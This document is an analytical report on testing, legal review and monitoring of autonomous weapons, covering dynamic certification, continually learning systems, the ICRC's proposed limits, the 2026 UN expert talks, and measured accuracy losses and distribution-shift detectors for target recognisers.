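Kwik bases his kind of review on *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* by Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), whose main example is civilian. They would replace a single verdict on a system with a list of permitted combinations of use and context, which designers and regulators would keep revising. Hunting tanks on summer grassland would be one combination and hunting them in snow another. A later paper, *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), develops the idea and stresses real-time monitoring and a record of past decisions.

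Testing has three stages, and a system can return to an earlier one. In early-phase testing, engineers work in the laboratory with models of the system and its surroundings. In transitional testing, they take the system into the real world or realistic simulations, under close control, and put it in difficult situations to find its limits. In confirmatory testing, they remove the extra controls but keep monitoring the system, reducing the monitoring as they learn how it behaves.

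Bakirtzis and colleagues consider a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, but must not land on a robot delivering parcels below. The chance p₁ of losing the connection and the chance p₂ of regaining it are initially unknown. If the two are equal, they calculate that the chance of a safe delivery is about 93% or better. Trials may then show that p₁ and p₂ are unequal, so the designers recalculate with the model. They might then permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15, which could allow suburbs but exclude cities, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. To fly in a city, they could fit a better radio, add signal towers or have the drone wait on rooftops.

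The method is harder to apply to distinction. The drone's radio registers every lost connection, so engineers can count them and compare the result with 0.15. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent measure is the false-alarm rate, but nothing on board registers that an object flagged as a target was actually a tractor. Someone has to establish what the objects really were before anyone can revise the list of pairs.

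Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, also call for testing "cradle to grave", including after deployment, but they argue from the ethics of preparing for war. Fielding a poorly tested weapon makes a state more likely to harm innocent people later, so careful testing is part of preparing justly. They think one round of tests is not enough because no training data fully represent a war and operators struggle to notice when a weapon has left the conditions it can handle.

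To keep this affordable, they propose modular testing, in which the state writes rules in advance that link each kind of change, such as new training data or a new environment, to the tests it requires. These changes may also require another legal review. They concede that a "new" environment is hard to define, since a recogniser may work in one region and fail in another for reasons nobody foresaw. They would also field weapons gradually, allowing a few functions first and adding riskier ones as evidence grows. Their journal article, *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, adds that testers should compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job.

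### Weapons that learn in use

Continued assessment is hardest to avoid for a weapon that keeps learning after the army has fielded it. To approve such a weapon permanently, reviewers would have to judge every way that learning might change it. Some writers fear that the legal review would become invalid the first time the weapon learned something in the field. Kwik thinks they often overstate this, because learning adjusts individual weights (numbers inside a neural network), which does not fundamentally alter the system's behaviour. He still considers the worry valid, because the changes are gradual and invisible and nobody can say at which point a duty to review begins.

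*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the American directive also does not specify how often the military should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. It calls for an international forum to maintain validation standards and revise them as new failures come to light. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter control, a registry that records the state of the approved system and allows approval to be withdrawn after an unauthorised learning update. However a state defines too much change, its reviewers should measure from the version they approved, because a hundred small updates could add up to a large change even if each looks trivial compared with the one before.

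New learning can also damage old skills. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) describes an architecture for military systems that combines monitoring, retraining and recertification. It is meant partly to control catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old skills as it learns new ones. A munition that learned to ignore tractors in snow might start flagging them as targets again in summer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning in one setting can make a system worse elsewhere, even in environments that its training data covered. Assessment throughout service therefore has to cover old conditions as well as the ones that prompted the update.

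A state can avoid much of this by freezing the model before deployment, but Kwik points out that a frozen weapon adapts less well to an enemy who keeps changing tactics. As a compromise, the weapon could gather data in the field but change only through tested updates.

### Who tests the update during a war

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has asked who would test updates to military AI during a war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he said that older military software was upgraded every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. AI may need updates within hours or days, and without them it becomes outdated or the enemy corrupts it. Shanahan doubted that every update could go back to a central test site "in the heat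 of war". He wondered whether some members of each unit could qualify as testers and wear a special patch, as Top Gun graduates do.

Legal review has the same bottleneck. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the military lawyers McKee and Colclough describe a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors stop recognising the tanks. US Army rules require a new opinion from a central legal office when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. McKee and Colclough call this "a single point of failure". They suggest letting lawyers in the unit conduct preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve the basic system and lawyers in the theatre approve modifications.

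A hurried local test might miss an increase in false alarms on civilian vehicles, the errors that matter most for distinction. The unit wants the munition to find tanks again and will soon know whether it does. But an update that accepts more unusual outlines may also accept more tractors, and the unit has less reason to check for that. Suppose the update triples the invented munition's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. A test on 50 civilian vehicles would still produce no false alarms about 22% of the time, compared with about 60% if the rate had stayed at 1%, so a clean result is weak evidence that the update is safe.

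A central team could keep a large library of sensor recordings from identified vehicles. Units could then quickly run thousands of these recordings through the new software, along with some they had made of local tractors. This would work for a change in software but not for a new sensor, because the library would have no recordings from it.

### Law and cost

Kwik concedes that the law does not clearly require his scheme. Article 36 refers to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon, and he finds it difficult to derive a duty to keep reviewing after adoption from that wording. He recommends that the law develop towards continued review. The duty to respond in the field has firmer support, because Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians. Kwik argues that it is unreasonable for commanders to carry on as before once they have reports that the drones are attacking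 civilians.

Kwik's argument leaves armies with an incentive to collect few reports, because their officers are then less exposed to blame. The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them, and Kwik says a court cannot establish criminal intent if the commander did not know of the risk. He assumes good faith throughout, but an army could neglect this work simply because it had other uses for the money. A state could reduce the problem by approving the weapon only on condition that reports are collected.

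Kwik acknowledges that following up every attack to collect data takes people and reconnaissance away from other tasks, and that poorer states may be unable to sustain a permanent review. He suggests requiring manufacturers to build recording equipment into the weapons. That would save labour, but a recording may not establish who was really there.

### The first victims

In the drone case, the army learns of the fault only because the drones have killed people. Kwik acknowledges that initial failures may be unavoidable and aims to stop them recurring. Critics could object that this turns the local population into test subjects. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their approach with the staged approval of new drugs, but people in a drug trial may benefit from the treatment and normally agree to take part, which the civilians in the drone case have not done.

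Kwik can answer that his scheme adds to the existing duties without replacing any. The army in his example had already tested and reviewed the drone, so under the ordinary system the first victims would still have died, and more people would have died after them. This answer holds only if provisional approval does not make officials less demanding. An official who expects more data from the field may be tempted to approve a weapon sooner. Reviewers could guard against this by asking for as much evidence before approval as they would if no field data were going to follow.

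A better reply is to collect as much of the data as possible before the weapon can fire. Davidovic and Regan describe shadow testing, in which a system decides what it would do in a real situation but cannot do it. The drones could fly over the region unarmed, and analysts would investigate each person the drones flagged. If the drones flagged a farmer in patterned clothing, the analysts would record a false alarm and the farmer would be unharmed. Transitional testing could collect similar data under close supervision, and gradual fielding could then begin in places without civilians.

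A shadow trial could still miss rare faults. If the drone misidentified one in 5,000 civilians it saw, a trial involving 1,000 civilians would have only an 18% chance of revealing the fault, and an army at war may not have time for a much larger one. The analysts would also have to find out who the flagged people were. In territory the army can observe only from the air, they may be unable to tell a farmer from a fighter, in which case the trial would reveal little about the false-alarm rate.

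## The case for limits where compliance cannot be verified

Trials and field reports reveal a weapon's errors only if someone can establish what it was aiming at. The ICRC wants armies to restrict or give up weapons for which this is impossible. It set out the legal reasoning in its position paper on autonomous weapons, first published in October 2025, and wants states to write the resulting bans and limits into a treaty.

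### The ICRC's argument

A soldier who fires at a tank chooses the target, place and time, whereas people who activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, or where or when. The ICRC's argument starts from this difference and has six steps.

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot hand that judgement to a machine.
2. Nobody intervenes after activation, so users have to make the judgement beforehand.
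3. The judgement must cover every strike the weapon might make, whoever or whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Users must allow for all the relevant changes that they can reasonably foresee.
4. A change between activation and strike can invalidate the judgement. Such changes become more likely over a larger area, a longer time and a more fluid situation.
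5. Users can therefore judge all the possible strikes only if there are few possible outcomes. They cannot do it for weapons whose effects they are unable to understand, predict and explain, and it is hard to see how they could do it for weapons that target people. States should ban both.
6. States should restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area, number of strikes and absence of civilians. Users should also be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

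The second step depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that starts at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. It cites a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

The third step is very demanding. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if users can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. The invented munition fails this test near the winter towns, where Wood would leave the commander to weigh the risk. The ICRC also considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it, so an army could not excuse an attack by saying it had never tested its recogniser in snow. In a review before use, a missing test is a gap for engineers to fill, but on the ICRC's view it is already a reason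 not to launch.

It is less clear what counts as predicting a weapon's effects. The ICRC expects weapons that use machine learning to be among the unpredictable ones, and it doubts that a commander could rely on probability distributions to anticipate what a complex swarm will do. Gunners rely on probabilities too, because shells scatter, but they know how to correct for wind and temperature. With a recogniser, nobody may know how far snow has changed the false-alarm rate. A well-tested recogniser might still count as predictable in familiar conditions, because the ICRC requires only "a reasonable degree of certainty", though it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

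### How the limits work

The limits reduce how much an army needs to know about its weapon's accuracy. The clearest example is restricting the weapon to places without civilians. Suppose the army launches the invented munition only over areas it has found to be clear, and ten civilian vehicles still get in for every 200 lawful targets. The table compares these areas with the winter towns, where there were 9,800 civilian vehicles per 200 lawful targets. The figures are based on the assumption that the munition still flags 95% of lawful targets.

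| False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, winter towns | Alarms that are right, cleared areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as tested | 66% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 16% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 2% | 95% |

Even if snow made the recogniser flag every civilian vehicle it saw, 95% of its alarms in the cleared areas would be right. The army therefore needs to know how many civilians are present there, but hardly needs to know the false-alarm rate.

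Limits on duration and area keep down the number of civilians a weapon may encounter. If civilian vehicles enter a cleared area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one arrives is about 5% during a half-hour flight and 63% during a ten-hour flight. A larger area has more roads into it, and the weather is more likely to change during a longer flight.

The limit on targets mainly addresses shifts in meaning. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike the requisitioned bus, these seldom change their role. They are also easier to recognise. For example, the ICRC says a weapon is unlikely to confuse the sonar signature and shape of a military submarine with those of a merchant ship. The abandoned army trucks that carried families are a borderline case, and a treaty would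 have to settle whether they are military "by nature".

A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm a weapon can do before somebody checks the results, although it doesn't make the weapon more accurate. The cap would have to cover everything launched together, because fifty munitions with the same software could all make the same mistake.

A supervisor with time to act can catch changes that nobody foresaw, such as families climbing into a truck. In the ICRC's view, a weapon's speed does not justify omitting supervision. The law may require an attacker to use a different weapon that leaves time to intervene, if doing so is feasible.

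Most armies already observe limits like these. The ICRC reports that many autonomous weapons are fixed in place and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time, with mines the main exception. The proposed rules would therefore most affect the mobile, offensive weapons that armies are now developing.

### People, warships and radars

These limits do much less to protect people whom the weapon targets directly. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, so cutting a flight from ten hours to half an hour makes little difference. Clearing the area of civilians doesn't solve the problem either, because soldiers are wounded or surrender in the same places where the weapon searches for targets.

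Wounded and surrendering soldiers are also hard to recognise. The ICRC mentions wounded soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. To a sensor, the last group could look like attackers. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium, France and others take it as a surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to negotiate. Wood may be right that machines can recognise raised hands, but some soldiers are too badly hurt to raise them. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise defenceless soldiers might leave no survivors, and the law forbids conducting hostilities on that basis.

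The argument is weaker for warships and radars. A warship normally remains a military objective throughout a patrol, few civilians are nearby at sea, and a radar's emissions help identify it. A military can keep shifts in appearance, proportions and meaning small for such targets, and the ICRC would restrict but not ban weapons used against them.

Many of the objects these weapons target have people inside. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons that react to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The ban would not cover a munition that targets tanks, even though such a munition may kill a crew member who is already wounded. A defender of this distinction between people and objects could reply that a tank remains a military objective as long as somebody can drive it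 or fire its gun. That explains why the attack may be lawful, but it does not reduce the danger to the wounded crew member.

### From restricting mines to banning them

The ICRC regards mines that a victim sets off as rudimentary autonomous weapons and takes their history as a precedent. States began with limits, in a 1907 convention that required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, but states soon found it insufficient, and in 1996 they added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. A year later, most states decided that these measures still did not protect people well enough and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Mines that target vehicles remained lawful, subject to restrictions. The ICRC wants the same approach for autonomous weapons, with some banned and the rest restricted.

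The comparison is limited because a simple pressure mine has no recogniser and can lie in the ground for years, whereas a loitering munition may fly for an hour. Critics could argue that a strict time limit would have prevented much of the harm from mines. The ICRC can reply that the 1996 protocol did limit duration, and states still wanted a ban. But the ICRC's proposals for weapons that attack objects rely on the same type of measure. If armies could not be trusted to fence and monitor minefields, they might not keep civilians out of an autonomous weapon's area either.

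The ICRC considers bans most successful when they come before armies have adopted a weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. It admits that military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. States can also leave a ban they have accepted, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that European countries have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty because of Russian threats.

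### Who monitors the limits

Opponents of a ban on anti-personnel weapons object that it would also rule out a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The practical difficulty with the rest of the ICRC's proposal is that somebody has to check that users keep within the limits.

If an army may use an autonomous weapon only in areas without civilians, it needs observers or drones to keep watching those areas, because one that is clear at noon may have civilians in it by one o'clock. Whoever is watching must also be able to tell civilians from lawful targets. If several trucks are moving through a valley, they have to find out whether any are carrying civilians, which is the same problem that the limit was meant to avoid. The limit works best in places that contain only the enemy's obvious military equipment, such as parts of the open sea or areas with barriers around them. Near a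 town, it may mean that the army can't use the weapon at all.

Human supervision can fail when an army most wants autonomy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct human control. Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. This would keep the weapon from remaining a danger indefinitely, but until the mechanism operates, the weapon could still strike a truck that a family has just got into.

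### Whether users can finish verification before launch

Sari disputes the ICRC's claim that users must complete their assessment before activation. He argues that users cannot fully meet the duty to verify at that point, because it applies to the particular thing about to be struck and nobody yet knows what that will be. The duty continues until someone or something has identified the target.

The same reasoning applies to proportionality. The rule covers only attacks on military objectives, so users have to verify the target before they can assess proportionality. If they cannot finish verifying the target at activation, they cannot finish the proportionality assessment then either. Sari notes that in 2021 researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had already left open how long an assessment made before activation remains valid.

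If he is right, the ICRC has good reason to worry about what happens after launch, but its limits cannot complete the verification. If the munition finds a tank in an empty valley, the limits make it very likely that the target is lawful, but something still has to confirm that the object is a tank. An army that observed every limit would still need evidence of how well the recogniser identifies tanks in snow.

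Supporters of review before use would have to accept that an approved operating envelope cannot complete the verification either. But they might benefit if the weapon is allowed to carry out the last part of verification, because its users would not have to foresee every strike in the way the ICRC demands. A very reliable recogniser could then make some launches lawful that the ICRC would rule out. Both sides would have more reason to want a radio link that lets a person look at the target before impact.

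### What the UN expert group agreed

The UN's group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains elements for a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be binding. According to the UN transcript of the final day, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the elements to create no new legal obligations.

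The chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the adopted text to the convention's parties a few days later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text includes a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. He said these measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects "in different circumstances". This addresses changed conditions, though in very general terms.

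Earlier drafts contain more detail on testing and review. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for a review of modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Like most existing triggers for review, this could cover a change to the weapon, such as a new heat sensor, but not a change in its surroundings, such as snow. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete "significant", which it considered too permissive. It also warned against testing based on "realistic simulations".

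The ICRC reports that by July the draft called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. For the hypothetical munition, this should have included testing on tractors in the snow. The draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It prohibited use where the effects of an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

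In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, the chair explained his last revisions. He had replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" throughout because he found them unhelpfully ambiguous. But "material" leaves as much room for disagreement as "substantially" does in the American directive. He had also weakened a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon. The text now required only that they *can* understand it.

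The adopted wording may differ from these drafts. Austria complained at the United Nations session that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down".

By July, the draft lacked two of the ICRC's central proposals. It had no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and the group had removed an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both in August, but the chair mentioned neither when he listed his main changes on 3 September. Without them, the elements rely heavily on testing and human judgement, and users would decide for themselves which targets were too uncertain to attack.

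### The Review Conference and the positions of states

The parties to the convention met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, the United States, Russia and Israel had indicated that they would oppose binding rules, and the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. At least 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a strict timetable for agreeing on binding rules.

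The conference extended the experts' work through 2027 and 2028 and left the instrument's legal form open. Anews reports that the parties had met to formally review the convention, but procedural disputes prevented them from doing so. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

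Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The coalition counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty at the November conference, Anews reports, and in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These figures measure different commitments, and a state can support negotiating an instrument without accepting the ICRC's limits.

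Russia objects to more than the timing. At the September session that the United Nations transcribed, its delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions or bans, claimed that the weapons have humanitarian advantages, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria replied that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. China asked for a mandate that all sides could accept.

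The United Kingdom welcomed the experts' report and asked for a way forward with broad support, but it had not joined the 42 states in 2025. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping a human involved. If Britain did drop the requirement, its safeguards would depend more on where its forces used the weapons and against what.

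States that want a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines when they could not reach consensus. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots suggested the UN General Assembly as a forum. The United States, Russia and Israel could not veto a treaty negotiated there, but it would not bind them unless they joined. The United States never ratified the mine ban, although WGCU reports that over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile.

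## How far accuracy falls under a shift, and whether the shift can be noticed

In published experiments, recognisers lose far more than a point or two of accuracy when conditions change. Most of these experiments use public collections of pictures, often of civilian vehicles, but the few figures available from military programmes are no better. If the losses were only a point or two, an army could allow for them when it approved a weapon, and re-testing, field reports and limits on use would matter much less.

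### Measured losses

Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a public collection of these pictures, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on two simple scenes from this collection, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory site, a town and woodland. The network correctly identified the type of 96.8% of vehicles in unseen pictures of the training scenes, but only 22.8% in the new scenes. Random guessing would have scored 2.5%.

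To find the cause, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the ground around them. It identified 75.6% of the missing vehicles in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% in the new ones. The original network had evidently learned the background along with the vehicles. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background explains only part of the loss. Testing on more pictures from the training scenes cannot expose this fault, because the background helps the network identify vehicles in those scenes. A recogniser trained and tested on one grassland range could therefore have the same fault without anyone noticing.

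Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle, keeping the amount of training data constant. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help. These figures are not rates of false engagement, because they count every confusion among the 40 types, including harmless ones such as mistaking one civilian truck for another.

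A new set of pictures may also be harder in itself, which would make the effect of the shift look larger than it is. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) allows for this. The researchers trained a detector to find vehicles in thermal pictures from drones and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses vehicles, reports ones that aren't there or puts them in the wrong place. The detector scored 63.3 on pictures from familiar collections, 50.8 on an unfamiliar collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on an unfamiliar one that drones had filmed from much lower. When the researchers added real thermal pictures from the new collections to the training data, the last two scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. The lack of local data had therefore lowered those scores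 by about 17 and 27 points.

Eker and colleagues also converted colour photographs from the new collections into artificial thermal images. Training on these together with greyscale copies of the photographs recovered at best 60–70% of the lost accuracy. An army could do the same for a region it had photographed only in colour, but it would still need real thermal images to check the result.

Retraining the same network can also produce very different accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, who work mainly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 copies of one network on the same synthetic radar pictures of military vehicles. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. On real pictures taken from similar angles, their accuracy ranged from 70% to 87%, even though the researchers had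 used some of those pictures to tune the training. On 114 real pictures from a steeper angle, it ranged from 11% to 96%. That set is small and has only two vehicle types, but the spread suggests that a retrained recogniser may not behave like the one that passed the test.

Other studies report losses across regions and viewpoints:

- Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors on aerial photographs of New Zealand. The detectors scored 53–63 out of 100 at finding cars in Utah, and 69–75 after the researchers had adapted them with generated pictures. Without a score for detectors trained in Utah, it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the move.
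- Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, found that even their best detector missed over 40% of drones. The choice of training data mattered more than the size of the model.
- *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that two older detectors lost 30% and 50% of their performance when researchers moved them from ground-level pictures to aerial ones. This was for finding people at all, which is much easier than telling soldiers from civilians.

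None of these figures shows how often a recogniser would mistake a civilian object for a lawful target, the error that matters most for distinction. An army would have to measure that rate separately.

### The Air Force experiment and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was trained on one sensor's angled views of single surface-to-surface missiles. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so nobody can tell from his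 account which change caused the errors.

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven's accuracy, which Air Force Times summarises. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. She said that in Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks, could not tell which ones had lost their turrets, and failed again in snow. Scores of 10–30% began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite pictures and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms. Manson stresses that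 this took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

No newer overall accuracy figure seems to be public. Manson says the Pentagon began collecting pictures of Chinese ships in 2023 and now has an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy at sea is still disappointing, and a drop of spray on a lone camera can interrupt tracking. Meanwhile, use of Maven has grown greatly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the wider Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS says the software's performance has improved dramatically, but its evidence is about how fast targeting is and how many staff it needs, not recognition accuracy.

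Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and analysts are responsible for checking its labels. An analyst looking at a picture of a snowy field can see a tank that the software missed. When a munition searches on its own, no one is checking the images, so software would have to detect that conditions had changed.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

A recogniser usually produces a confidence score with each answer, and the simplest monitor would raise an alarm when confidence fell. That monitor would have missed the errors of Simpson's program, which stayed confident when it was wrong. Researchers have therefore built detectors that measure how far an input lies from the recogniser's training data.

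Rainey and colleagues tested a detector of this kind. A neural network converts a picture into successive lists of numbers. In their network, the last list before the answer has 256 numbers, and similar pictures have lists that are close together. The detector computes this list for each picture in a reference set of training pictures, scales each list, as a vector, to the same length, and measures its distance to its nearest neighbour. It then sets a threshold that only 1% of these distances exceed. The detector processes each new picture in the same way and flags it as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest reference picture exceeds the threshold.

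They applied the detector to all 50 networks, which they had trained on synthetic pictures with heavy artificial noise, and examined four in detail. The ranges in the table cover those four.

| Pictures | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic pictures with the same noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Synthetic pictures without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real pictures, similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
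| Real pictures, steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged all 7,200 photographs of household objects and all 7,200 images of random noise as unfamiliar, so it works on inputs unrelated to the task. But its flags were a poor guide to how accurately the networks classified vehicles. It flagged far more of the clean synthetic pictures than the real ones, yet the networks classified the synthetic ones more accurately. On pictures from steeper angles, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity cannot substitute for a measure of performance.

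The errors the detector missed matter more for civilians. Among the real pictures from a similar angle that it did not flag, the four networks still got 8–24% wrong. This is one detector on one type of imagery, and others may do better, but every detector of this kind measures whether a picture resembles earlier ones, not whether the recogniser has classified it correctly.

### Counting flags across many munitions

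A single flag is weak evidence that conditions have changed, because some objects look unusual in any conditions. A batch test compares a group of field objects with the test data. Suppose the detector on the invented munition flagged 2% of objects during testing. At that rate it would flag about four of 200 objects in the field, but it flags 12. If nothing had changed, fewer than one in 1,000 batches of that size would produce 12 or more flags, so the army has good reason to investigate.

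A munition that encounters only 20 objects before it strikes can't produce such evidence. An alarm triggered by the first flag would go off on 33% of flights even if nothing had changed. Requiring three flags would cut these false alarms to 0.7% of flights, but the alarm would also miss most real shifts. If winter tripled the flag rate from 2% to 6%, for example, the alarm would go off on only 12% of flights.

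Pooling data from ten munitions that see 20 objects each raises the chance of catching the winter shift from 12% to 77%. With the alarm set to go off at ten flags among the 200 objects, the risk of a false alarm stays at 0.7%. But the munitions need a way to send their scores back, which jamming may prevent, and some will have struck before the tenth flag arrives.

The calculation also assumes that the objects are independent, so 20 sightings of the same snow-covered tractor should not count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Pooling data from all ten munitions can hide a shift when only one is flying over snow, so analysts would have to group the data by place and weather. An army that keeps testing new batches will also get false alarms eventually. If each batch has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 batches is about even.

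Counting flags discards information, because a score just under the threshold counts the same as a very low one. Other batch tests use all the scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of scores below each possible value in the test data and in the field data, and finds the largest gap. Another method pools the pictures from both sets and links near neighbours in the network's internal space. If few links connect a test picture with a field picture, the sets are different. Researchers can also use this method to estimate the Henze–Penrose divergence, which measures the separation between whole sets. Rainey and colleagues tried this measure and report results similar to those of their single-picture detector. A batch test can show more reliably that conditions have changed, but not whether the change does harm.

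Batch tests can also reveal a shift in proportions, even when every vehicle looks familiar. The invented munition flagged 48% of vehicles as targets on the summer range, where half were lawful targets. On the winter roads, where only 2% were, it would flag about 3%. A monitor tracking the share flagged would detect the drop within a few dozen vehicles. The share alone would not show whether there were fewer tanks or the recogniser had begun to miss them. Working out the new error rate is harder still.

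### Shifts that leave the scores normal

Shaya describes a type of error that a detector could miss entirely. It can occur when a library of reference pictures shows all but a few vehicles from a certain angle. Shaya simulated this with a 45-degree gap between the angles. The networks correctly identified only 9% of the missing vehicles, compared with 22% when the library had no pictures of any vehicle at that angle. They assigned 89.5% of the pictures of missing vehicles to types that the library did show from that angle. A detector might well not flag these pictures, because the angle was familiar from other vehicles. Shaya calls the misidentifications confident but gives no confidence scores.

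Shaya's remedy uses the radar's viewing angle rather than the picture itself. The weapon's computer can work out how far that angle is from the one in the nearest library picture of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. An army could add similar checks on the date, temperature and position, all of which a munition can record. Such checks would have caught the move from desert to jungle without any statistics. But they cover only conditions that somebody has thought to list, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that recognisers can fail on variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant.

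Enemies also change their appearance on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times (in the article carried by Air Force Times) that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Such camouflage mostly causes misses. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, are more concerned about deliberate deception, in which changes a person would hardly notice make a recogniser give a wildly wrong answer. They cite laboratory cases in which recognisers took a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. Someone who knew how the monitor worked could also try to keep its score normal. Batch tests protect less against this than against the weather, because snow covers a whole region, while an enemy may alter only a handful of objects.

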